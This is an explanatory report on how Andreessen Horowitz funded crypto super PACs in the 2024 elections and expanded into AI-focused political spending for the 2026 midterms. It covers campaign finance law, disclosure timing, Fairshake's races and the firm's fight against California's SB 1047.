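# How Andreessen Horowitz widened its political giving from crypto to AI in the 2026 midterms

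## The firm, super PACs and the law on political money

Andreessen Horowitz, also called a16z, is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Marc Andreessen, who co-created the early web browser Mosaic, and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. In the 2024 elections the firm was one of the main funders of the cryptocurrency industry's campaign to elect friendly members of Congress. In the two-year election cycle ending with the November 2026 midterms, it funded that campaign again and added a second, for candidates who want light federal rules on artificial intelligence and limits on state AI laws. By May 2026 the firm and its founders had given more than $115 million, more than any other known donor in the cycle, according to a New York Times analysis that Engadget reported in *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*.

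### The firm's business

A venture capital firm collects money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy stakes in young private companies. Most of those stakes return little or nothing, so a few big successes have to cover the losses on the rest. The firm can usually cash out when a company lists its shares on a stock exchange or is bought by a larger company, often many years later. It typically charges its investors a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and keeps around a fifth of the profit, so its partners grow rich mainly when some of their companies become enormous. A law that decides what a whole class of start-ups may sell can affect dozens of the firm's holdings at once.

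The firm's past investments include Meta, Lyft, Airbnb and the crypto exchange Coinbase. In January 2026 it announced more than $15 billion for new funds. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports that all US venture firms raised $66.1 billion in 2025, a weak year, so the new funds equalled more than a fifth of that total. The largest part, $6.75 billion, went into a fund for growth investments, and applications and infrastructure received $1.7 billion each, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026), an announcement from Cooley, the firm's lawyers.

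Early in 2026 the firm managed over $90 billion; the Latin Times also reports the firm's own later figure of more than $100 billion. Most of that is other people's money, tied up in companies, so the partners cannot simply spend it on elections. For scale, $115 million is about 0.13 per cent of $90 billion.

### The routes into federal politics

A US firm and its owners can legally fund a political aim in several ways. The limits in the table come from *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects and publishes filings on federal campaign money. A political action committee (PAC) is a group that registers with the FEC to raise and spend such money.

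| Route | Who may pay | Limit, 2025–26 | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a candidate | Individuals, not companies | $3,500 per election | Donor and amount |
| Company PAC | Staff and owners, by voluntary gifts | $5,000 per candidate per election | Larger donors, and all recipients |
| National party committee | Individuals, not companies | $44,300 a year, plus $132,900 a year for each special account | Donor and amount |
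| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other committees | None | Donor, amount and spending |
| Politically active nonprofit | Individuals and companies | None | Some of the spending, seldom the donors |
| Lobbying | Individuals and companies | None | Client, cost and subject |

The limit on gifts to a candidate applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 in a normal race. Since the Supreme Court's *McCutcheon* ruling of 2014, they can give that much to any number of candidates. A person can also give a party's national committees up to $1,063,200 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). That is $132,900 in ordinary gifts across the three committees, plus $132,900 for each of their seven special accounts, which cover conventions, legal costs and buildings. Party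 money became more useful to candidates mid-cycle, on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The caps on individuals' gifts to parties did not change, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

The ceiling of a million dollars a year does not apply to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the donors that super PACs must refuse: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

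Nonprofits also offer donors privacy. Critics use the term "dark money" for election spending by groups that do not disclose their donors. One case from this cycle involves Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports state AI safety rules and received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. The nonprofit set up three super PACs. Anthropic then said it had not meant its gift for federal elections. As The Nation (2026) observed, this left outsiders unable to tell whose money the super PACs were spending.

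The last route is lobbying, which means paying people to press a case with lawmakers and officials. It continues no matter who wins an election, and those who do it must file quarterly reports showing how much they spend and which subjects they lobby on.

### What the courts allowed in 2010

Super PACs exist because of two court rulings, nine weeks apart. The first involved Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation that had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for president, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand within 30 days of the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts, and for any message that openly urged a vote for or against a candidate. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down both bans, 5–4. According to the FEC's summary (2010), the Court reasoned that government may limit political money only to prevent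 corruption, and that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". An independent expenditure is spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate and is not arranged with the candidate, the campaign or a party. The Court left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules.

*Citizens United* freed independent spending but left in place the caps on gifts to groups that spend. At the time, an individual could give a political committee no more than $5,000 a year. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to take money only from individuals and make only independent expenditures, had already sued over that cap. On 26 March 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that since the Supreme Court had found that independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that does nothing else cannot corrupt either.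 It struck down the cap for such groups but kept the duty to register and report, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate (FEC 2010). Within months, the FEC issued advisory opinions that let companies and unions give to these committees as well.

Critics attack this premise. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a super PAC's money can determine who is able to run and how a new member later votes on the donors' bills. The effect on votes is hard to prove because donors pick candidates who already agree with them. The argument has a bigger legal problem, because the Supreme Court repeated in its June 2026 ruling that only the exchange of money for official acts counts as corruption and that "undue influence" does not justify a limit, according to the FEC's *Supreme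 Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Since the critics mostly object to influence, they could lose in court even if their factual claims are right.

### One gift, three totals

Super PACs must still disclose their finances, and the timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. In an election year, a super PAC reports its income monthly or quarterly and names everyone who has given more than $200 that year. It reports its election spending much faster. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* gives a deadline of 48 hours once spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Both periods begin when the advertisement runs.

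If a donor gives $1 million on 3 March 2026 to a super PAC that reports monthly, the public does not learn of the donation until 20 April, when the March report is due. That report lists the donor's name, the date and the amount.

On 10 April the super PAC passes the $1 million to an affiliate, a second super PAC that works only for Democrats. Such transfers are common. *Crypto and AI PACs*, from Molly White's independent newsletter Citation Needed, shows that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, makes them, as do Leading the Future, the AI network that the firm helps to fund, and its rival Public First. Both committees will disclose the transfer in their April reports, due on 20 May. The affiliate's report will name the first super PAC as the source and will not name the donor.

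On 1 May the affiliate spends the $1 million on television advertisements for a House candidate whose primary is on 2 June. By the end of 3 May it must report the amount, the candidate and whether it supports or opposes them. Viewers see only the affiliate's name, in a line at the end of the advertisement. To find the donor, they have to look up the affiliate, find the transfer, which won't be public for another two and a half weeks, and then search the first committee's filings. Until the transfer is public, the affiliate appears to have spent $1 million that it never received, a discrepancy White also warns about in the tracker.

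Voters may not learn who gave to a super PAC late in a campaign until after the vote. The last regular report before the general election of 3 November 2026 covered gifts up to 14 October, so a super PAC that took $1 million on 15 October did not have to name the donor until 3 December.

The same $1 million now appears in three public totals: what donors gave, what committees received and what committees spent on races. Adding them gives $3 million, and the total for committee receipts alone will show $2 million unless the compiler removes the transfer. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, says her own three headline figures "aren't additive". In her numbers from around June 2026, published in Citation Needed's *Money flow*, crypto and AI companies and people linked to them had given $387.1 million, of which $215.8 million went to the super PACs on her list. Other donors gave those super PACs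 $96.1 million more, for receipts of $311.9 million, and the super PACs had spent $91.6 million on races. The three totals add up to $790.6 million, but donors had given only $483.2 million. The totals also differ because some money goes to parties and candidates, and because committees save money between cycles. Those on the tracker had begun this cycle with $70.5 million from the last one.

All these figures come from the committees' own reports, and for most of the cycle nobody could punish a false report with a civil fine. The FEC needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and has had two since 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counted a backlog of more than 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The Senate was due to vote on two new commissioners on the evening of 7 December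 2026. Throughout, FEC staff kept publishing reports and querying missing data, the law stayed in force, and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

### Preemption

Much of the AI money concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on an entire subject.

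Federal preemption can remove state rules without putting federal ones in their place, as it did with air fares. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of fares, and in the same act it barred states from making or enforcing laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. Under that provision, the Supreme Court stopped state attorneys general from policing misleading fare advertisements in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). The federal minimum wage, by contrast, is a floor, and any state may set a higher minimum. A bill's effect therefore depends on how much state law it displaces and what, if anything, replaces that law.

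### What the midterms decided

On 3 November 2026 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 in the Senate. Most states also elected legislators and governors, who write and sign state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*), including at least 258 House seats (Scripps News, 2026, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*). From January 2027 a federal AI law will need Democratic votes in both chambers, plus either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

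November is often too late for a donor who wants to influence what members of Congress think about one subject. Many districts are safe seats, where forecasters are nearly certain which party will win. Voters there effectively choose their representative months earlier, in the primary that picks each party's nominee. Far fewer people vote in primaries, and they can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates from the same party.

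In a hypothetical district where 300,000 people vote in November and split 70 to 30, an outside group would have to change more than 60,000 votes to alter the result. If 60,000 people vote in the larger party's four-candidate primary, about 21,000 votes may be enough to win the nomination and, in effect, the seat. Spending $1 million on advertising comes to about $3 for each November voter and about $17 for each primary voter. A few states are partial exceptions. California and Washington, for example, put every candidate on one primary ballot and send the top two to November, so two members of the same party can face each other again when many more people vote.

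## How the firm paid for crypto's election campaign in 2024

Andreessen Horowitz put $47 million into the 2024 congressional elections through a group of super PACs focused solely on cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The super PACs spent about $130 million on congressional races and developed a method that the AI committees adopted two years later. They also gained a reputation for deciding elections, which the results only partly support.

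### What the industry and the firm wanted

Crypto companies began the 2024 election cycle with a bad reputation in Washington. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year sentence for an $8 billion fraud. *Cryptobros United*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2024), puts his known spending on the 2022 elections at more than $40 million, mostly for Democrats. Bankman-Fried said he had given Republicans about as much through groups that hide their donors. Schwartz (2024) reported in Fortune's crypto newsletter that after the collapse, the industry's bills stalled in Congress and the parties split over how to regulate crypto.

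The industry's main opponent was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC argued in court that the law should treat cryptocurrency like stocks and bonds. Trading firms would then have to follow a wide range of disclosure and investor-protection laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (2024). The companies wanted lighter regulation by a smaller agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Some were also fighting lawsuits from the SEC, which sued the payments company Ripple in December 2020 and the exchanges Coinbase and Kraken in 2023. The SEC sought nearly $2 billion in penalties from Ripple, which thought it should pay at most $10 million. Claypool found that four of the eight companies then funding the crypto super PACs had settled SEC charges or were still fighting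 them.

Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, described the campaign as a request for regulation. In a post quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), he wrote, "We have come to DC asking to establish [rules]." Critics answered that the securities laws already covered crypto and that a special regime would mostly exempt companies from them. Both descriptions fit the same bills, because a law that moves tokens from the SEC to a smaller agency establishes rules and also removes stricter ones.

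The firm's crypto arm was worth $7.6 billion, according to *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push with additional $25 million donation* (Schwartz, 2024). It had invested in Coinbase, where Marc Andreessen sat on the board, and, according to Claypool, in Ripple. It also held tokens directly, and a token is worth much less if American exchanges cannot legally sell it. By a rough estimate, if the partners keep the usual fifth of the profits, they would recover $47 million from a rise of about 3% in the portfolio's value.

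In *Politics and the Future*, published in December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced that the firm would "for the first time, get involved with politics". He called its partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back any candidate in favour of technology and oppose any who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. He already listed AI among these technologies, ahead of crypto. A week later, Dixon explained the firm's gift to Fairshake, the new crypto super PAC, in a16z crypto's *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*. He wrote that talking to lawmakers had persuaded him that crypto could counter the lobbies of the big banks and big technology companies only by showing that it "can be a force, too".

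### Fairshake and its donors

That super PAC, Fairshake, registered with the FEC on 23 March 2023. White credits Chris Lehane, a political consultant who sits on Coinbase's board, with helping to set it up. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, became its spokesman. Fairshake has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republican candidates and Protect Progress for Democratic ones. On 18 December 2023, more than ten months before the election, Fairshake (2023) announced that the three groups had raised $78 million.

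Three donors gave most of the money, in very similar amounts. The dates and sums below come from the FEC filings collected in Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, part of White's tracker for the 2024 cycle.

| Gifts to Fairshake | a16z | Coinbase | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | $5m (23 October) | $5m (3 November) | none |
| December 2023 | $14m (13 December) | $15.5m (20 December) | $20m (15 December) |
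| May 2024 | $25m (30 May) | $25m (30 May) | $25m (15 May) |
| Total | $44m | $45.5m | $45m |

Together they account for about 83% of the $162.5 million that the tracker shows Fairshake raising. Jump Crypto, a trading company, gave $15 million, and the investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss gave $5 million between them. Blockworks' *A16z backs crypto super PACs with $25M donation* reports that the firm had also given $1.5 million to each affiliate in 2023, which brings its total to $47 million.

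Many accounts, including Claypool's and *Fairshake*, a profile by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, credit these gifts to Andreessen and Horowitz personally. The firm objected in August 2024 that it had made the gifts itself and that the founders had given Fairshake nothing of their own. The filing for the May gift, which White reproduced, supports the firm's account. It has one line for $25 million from AH Capital Management, the firm's legal name, and two "memo" lines that attribute $12.5 million to each founder as an owner. Adding all three lines would count the gift twice, for a total of $50 million. Separately, the founders planned personal gifts to Donald Trump's campaign that summer, as *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported.

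### The method

Fairshake's money was useful well before the group spent much of it. By June 2024 it had raised more than any other super PAC in the country and still had $107 million in hand, according to White's figures. Candidates could see how much it had but had to guess where it would spend it. In Maryland, both leading candidates in the Democratic Senate primary expressed favourable views on crypto after Fairshake announced that it would spend on the race. Neither had posted about crypto on Twitter before, according to Politico reporting that Claypool cites. In Ohio and Montana, where two Democratic senators critical of crypto were up for re-election, Vlasto said the group had not decided whether to support or oppose them. Coinbase's head of US policy said the two senators were not targets and had "an opportunity".

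The super PACs supported allies in both parties. They spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, win Senate seats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). They also spent about $3 million each to support the Republicans Jim Banks in Indiana and Jim Justice in West Virginia. In a US House primary in Alabama, Protect Progress spent $2.4 million supporting the Democrat Shomari Figures and nearly $240,000 opposing a rival. The spending favored Republicans overall, according to Citation Needed. Helping some Democrats still made practical sense, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party could expect to have that many seats. In May 2024, the Senate had passed a measure to overturn an SEC bulletin on crypto by 60–38, with votes from both parties.

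Fairshake spent heavily against a few opponents. By White's count in the summer of 2024, the super PACs had opposed Democrats in the California Senate primary and in New York's 16th district without supporting anyone else in those races. A donor who mainly wanted a friendly winner would normally back a candidate. Spending only to defeat someone makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, and Axios' *Bernie Moreno's crypto dream in the Ohio Senate race* (2024) described the industry's hopes for Ohio in similar terms.

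The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto. They talked about "fairness" and "integrity" instead, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami, and Fortune (2024) reported after the election that those in battleground races had avoided the subject altogether. Praising a candidate for supporting crypto might well have lost votes, since Pew Research Center surveys cited by Claypool found that about 17% of Americans had ever used cryptocurrency and that 75% of those who had heard of it lacked confidence in its safety and reliability. Claypool objects that voters could not tell from the advertisements what the sponsor wanted. There was at least one exception, a set of online advertisements against Katie Porter in California that went only to crypto owners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

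Fairshake and its affiliates also spent small sums on many candidates who hardly needed help. By May 2024 they had spent $46,160 supporting Gregory Meeks and $63,084 supporting Ritchie Torres, both Democrats with safe seats in New York City, and $118,034 supporting Tom Emmer, a senior House Republican from Minnesota. They later spent $108,545 supporting Ro Khanna in Silicon Valley, according to Follow the Crypto's *California*. These sums cannot have changed the results, and White interprets them as a way to buy or reward loyalty and to add cheap wins to the record.

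The committees spent a total of $132.9 million across 67 seats, by White's count, with half the seats getting $817,000 or less. More than half of the money went to the Senate races in Ohio, California, Michigan and Arizona. Donors gave more than the committees spent, with crypto companies contributing over $170 million in the cycle, more than a third of all the corporate money the FEC recorded, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026).

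### Katie Porter in California

Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman known for attacking large companies, ran in the March 2024 primary for an open Senate seat. According to Follow the Crypto, Fairshake spent $10,044,813 against her and nothing to support her opponents. One video accused her of taking campaign money from "the big banks, big pharma, and big oil", according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). Others called her a fake and a hypocrite. Google removed one of the ads for breaking its policies.

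Porter's record on crypto was thin. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with ties to Coinbase, gave her an F. It cited a letter about payments to crypto miners in Texas that she had signed with Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic. It also cited a vote against a crypto bill in a House committee, but the Los Angeles Times found that Porter was not on that committee and had not voted on the bill. Adam Schiff, the Democrat leading the race, got an A for one statement on his campaign website.

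Porter finished third. Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress". When she complained that billionaires had spent millions to "rig" the election, Vlasto thanked her for crediting Fairshake.

Under California's top-two system, Schiff could have faced Porter again in November, and he preferred a Republican opponent. He and his allies therefore ran statewide advertisements calling Steve Garvey, a Republican and retired baseball star, too conservative for California, which made Garvey better known and more attractive to Republican voters. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, a group often at odds with the crypto industry, told the Los Angeles Times that, given all this, he was "extremely skeptical" that the crypto advertisements had any effect. Sawyer Hackett, a spokesman for a committee that had backed Porter, thought the $10 million had probably contributed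 "a significant amount" to her loss.

The result supports Kelleher's view, though perhaps not as strongly as he put it. CoinDesk (2024) reported that Porter was level with Garvey when the crypto money arrived. Garvey finished with about 32% of the vote and Porter with about 15%, so she would have needed about twice as many votes to overtake him. Attacks on Porter could push Democrats towards Schiff or keep them at home, but they gave Republicans no reason to unite behind Garvey. Porter did do worse than in the last polls, so the advertisements may have lost her some votes. Even if she had come second, she would have had to beat Schiff in November.

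### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles most crypto bills, and after FTX he had called tokens "speculative products run by reckless companies". His Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, a former car dealer, had founded a company that puts car titles on a blockchain. Defend American Jobs spent $40,134,927 on the contest, about four times what crypto groups spent on any other race. Sludge (2024) found that nearly all of it went on advertising bought between 13 August and 12 September.

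Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election* shows that the committee reported the whole sum as support for Moreno, not opposition to Brown. The advertisements presented Moreno as a defender of jobs and communities, according to Salon (2024). Horowitz and his wife also gave Moreno's campaign $11,600 each, and Andreessen and his wife gave $3,300 each. Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen gave $33,200 to Brown's side.

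Moreno won, and a Fairshake spokesman took credit (Common Dreams, 2024). In August 2025 Tim Scott, the Republican who had taken over Brown's committee, told a blockchain conference in Wyoming that "the industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate" (Salem News, 2025). Scott was thanking a room of donors, so his remark is better evidence of what Republican leaders wanted the industry to hear than of what influenced voters.

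The claim is more plausible in Ohio than in California because the race was close. Moreno won by under four points, or about 206,000 votes out of 5.7 million. Brown would have kept his seat if one voter in 55 had switched to him from Moreno, and $40 million can pay for a lot of advertising to persuade voters.

But Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, and Trump carried it by about 11 points. Brown ran far ahead of his party's presidential candidate and still lost. Axios reported a New York Times/Siena poll from around the end of September that had Trump ahead by six points and Brown ahead of Moreno by four. By then Defend American Jobs had bought nearly all its advertising, though some of it may have run later. Moreno predicted that undecided voters would choose him, and something like that seems to have happened, as Trump's supporters settled on the Republican for the Senate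 too. Democratic senators in Montana and Pennsylvania lost on the same night. The crypto money may have supplied part of Moreno's margin, but nobody has shown that he would have lost without it. In November 2026 Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat against even more crypto money, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

The case that crypto money decided a race is stronger in Michigan, which the industry boasted about less. Protect Progress spent about $10 million to help Slotkin, who won by about 19,000 votes out of more than 5.5 million while Trump carried the state. With a margin that small, though, almost any large donor on her side could claim to have made the difference.

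### The 91% win rate

Fairshake and its affiliates are usually credited with a 91% win rate in 2024, though counts differ by a race or two. CryptoRank reported that 54 of the 58 candidates they supported had won (93%), but also gave a count of 52. In the primaries, CNBC credited Fairshake with backing the winning side in 33 of 35 races. Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024) compared this with a CoinDesk count of only 20 races in which the group had played a role in a win. After the general election, Stand With Crypto used a broader measure and counted 261 "pro-crypto" winners in the House, well over half the chamber.

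These figures don't account for how many of the candidates were likely to win anyway. White checked this for the 39 candidates Stand With Crypto endorsed in 2024 and found that forecasts had given 82% of them at least a 75% chance of winning. Of the 39, 27 had at least a 90% chance, and 32 already held office.

If the 27 strongest candidates each had a 90% chance of winning without any help, the next five a 75% chance and the last seven a 50% chance, they would win about 32 of the 39 races on average, or 81%. The 90% and 75% figures are the lowest that White's categories allow for those groups, and many safe seats are safer than that. With 99% for the strongest group and 85% for the next, the expected win rate rises to 88%.

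The comparison is not exact, because Stand With Crypto and Fairshake had different lists of candidates. Stand With Crypto stayed out of the Senate races in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona, according to Bankless' *Stand With Crypto Delivers 2024 Election Endorsements*, while Fairshake's affiliates spent the most in those three races. The candidates they backed won all three, which matters more than dozens of victories in safe seats. Fairshake did worse in close House races. In Colorado's 8th district, the Democrat Yadira Caraveo lost by about 2,500 votes, although Fairshake had reportedly spent more than $2 million supporting her. In southern California, the Republicans Mike Garcia and Michelle Steel lost their seats despite Fairshake's support.

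A high win rate can still influence politicians who don't examine how it was achieved. A member of Congress deciding how to vote on a crypto bill cannot know whether the $40 million decided the Ohio election, and may not want to risk facing similar spending. On 4 November 2024, the day before the election, the firm pledged another $23 million to Fairshake for the 2026 midterms.

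## Why the firm began to fund AI politics

The firm's November 2024 pledge to Fairshake was for crypto. The firm had no election fund for AI then, although it had spent much of the year fighting AI laws by other means. In August 2025, the firm and several partners launched an AI election fund called Leading the Future.

### The Little Tech Agenda

On 5 July 2024, the firm's two founders set out their politics in an essay, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to large, established technology companies. They call bad government policy "the #1 threat" to start-ups. In their account, big companies tend to seek complicated rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers cannot, a process known as regulatory capture. They argue that with fewer start-ups, productivity grows more slowly, and living standards and military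 strength suffer.

As evidence, they point out that American productivity grows more slowly now than it did before the 1970s. This is a weak reason to blame technology regulation, because software companies faced few rules during some of the slow decades. Their better examples are health care, education and housing, where rules are heavy and prices have risen fast.

The essay repeats Horowitz's December 2023 promise to judge politicians on technology alone, and adds that the firm will work with those who are undecided. Little of the essay is about AI. One of its six complaints about the federal government is that regulators were getting permission to treat AI as they had treated crypto. The others concern crypto itself, pressure on banks to drop start-ups, defence contracts, blocked takeovers and a proposed tax on unrealised gains (increases in the value of assets not yet sold). The last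 two matter to investors at least as much as to founders.

### The fight over SB 1047

By then the firm was fighting an AI bill in California. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, had passed the state senate on 21 May 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had yet needed that much computing. Developers of such models would have to test them for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut down any copy they still controlled. If a developer skipped these steps and a catastrophe followed, the state attorney general could sue. The penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

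Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, made its public case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse AI, and urged Californians to call their representatives. According to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

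Some of what the firm told the public was wrong. Midha said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for the harms in the bill. As Lovely points out, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The firm also warned of criminal liability. The bill did require developers to sign statements under penalty of perjury, but Wiener replied that only a deliberate lie counts as perjury. In a letter of 2 August 2024, a16z (2024) largely accepted this but argued that company officers would still have to swear to vague predictions about risk. This complaint about the drafting was fair, but much smaller than the firm's earlier ones.

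Wiener answered the claim that the bill would burden start-ups by pointing to its $100 million threshold. The firm replied that several start-ups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Its letter showed that the firm expected the law to reach its own investments, but not that the bill would cover them, because a company can raise that much without spending it on one model. A company that can spend $100 million on one model is also much larger than the garage start-up in the founders' essay. The firm had a better argument about open models, which anyone can download and alter. It read the bill as setting no minimum cost for altered copies, so a small company that modified a very large model could have come under the law.

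Both chambers passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). According to The Hill, he objected that a law for only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. The firm had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would catch small developers, though Newsom shared its worry about innovation. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to say how much the firm's campaign contributed to the veto.

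Martin Casado, another partner, told a Fortune conference that December that investors should have a voice in the debate over AI regulation but shouldn't drive it (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said. He admitted that he had been driving the debate and hoped academics and technologists would take over, but less than nine months later his firm was funding a super PAC.

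### The endorsement of Donald Trump

The founders endorsed Trump on their podcast on 16 July 2024, in the middle of the California fight. Their main reasons were taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen said the "final straw" was President Biden's proposal to tax unrealised gains at 25% a year. The tax would have applied only to people worth more than $100 million, although the essay had presented it as a threat to start-ups. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, and $844,600 to a joint committee of Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the firm.

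The founders' grievance about AI came partly from a meeting with Biden officials. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, also attended. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from September 2025, he recalled that powerful people in the administration expected only two or three companies to compete in AI and wanted tight control over them. That would have come close to banning the firm's business in AI, because it makes its money from new companies. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, judged policymakers more generously on the same podcast. He thought they had acted in good faith because they regretted leaving social media alone for so long.

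Trump's victory removed the threat from the White House, but states could still pass bills like SB 1047. The surest way to stop them was federal preemption.

### The launch of Leading the Future

The firm and OpenAI both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in the summer of 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). About eight weeks later, on 25 August, Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its supporters included the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to the founding statement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The group promised to back friendly candidates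 in both parties and oppose unfriendly ones, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

By February 2026, Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders had paid in $50 million of the promised $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* reported that the organisers said they wanted "sensible guardrails" rather than deregulation.

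Over the next two weeks, McCune gave several reasons for the firm's involvement. On X he wrote that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it the country's economic strength and security. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), an essay published on 4 September, focused more on domestic opponents. He argued that well-funded advocacy groups, some with money from established companies, were using fear to win rules that only big companies could survive. He cited SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, a New York bill, as examples of such rules. He wrote that the firm had built its political programme to defend start-ups against these groups.

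On the podcast, released on 8 September, he gave a more practical explanation. He said the moratorium had failed mainly because the industry "was just not organized well enough", and the firm had since been working out how to be better prepared for the next attempt. The gift to Leading the Future was part of that effort. This explanation is the most specific of the three and fits the dates best, though $100 million is a lot to arrange in eight weeks, and some of the planning may have started before the vote.

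McCune also said that the industry's political money was "dwarfed" by what effective altruists had spent over ten years. Donors in that movement give heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk. McCune offered no figures, and the spending he described went to think tanks and nonprofits, so even a correct total would not show that the industry was outspent in elections.

### What the firm owns in AI

The firm had invested heavily in AI before it gave any money to Leading the Future. In its letter on SB 1047, it told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Horowitz (2024) reports in *New Funds, New Era* that the firm raised $7.2 billion in April 2024, including $3.75 billion for growth investments, $1.25 billion for infrastructure and $1 billion for applications. Its January 2026 funds for the same three purposes totalled $10.15 billion, up from $6 billion in 2024. Not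 all of that money goes into AI, but the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund, which the firm raised in August 2026, is for the chips, memory, data centres and robots that AI needs (Cooley, 2026, *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund*).

a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* lists holdings that include the rocket company SpaceX, which now also develops AI models, the weapons maker Anduril, the driverless taxi company Waymo and the hardware start-up Unconventional AI. The firm has also backed Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, which was worth $1 billion in 2024. According to Lovely, Li published an article against SB 1047 that summer without mentioning her company's investors.

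The firm also owns shares in OpenAI, so it and Brockman, the two main funders of Leading the Future, both profit if OpenAI does.

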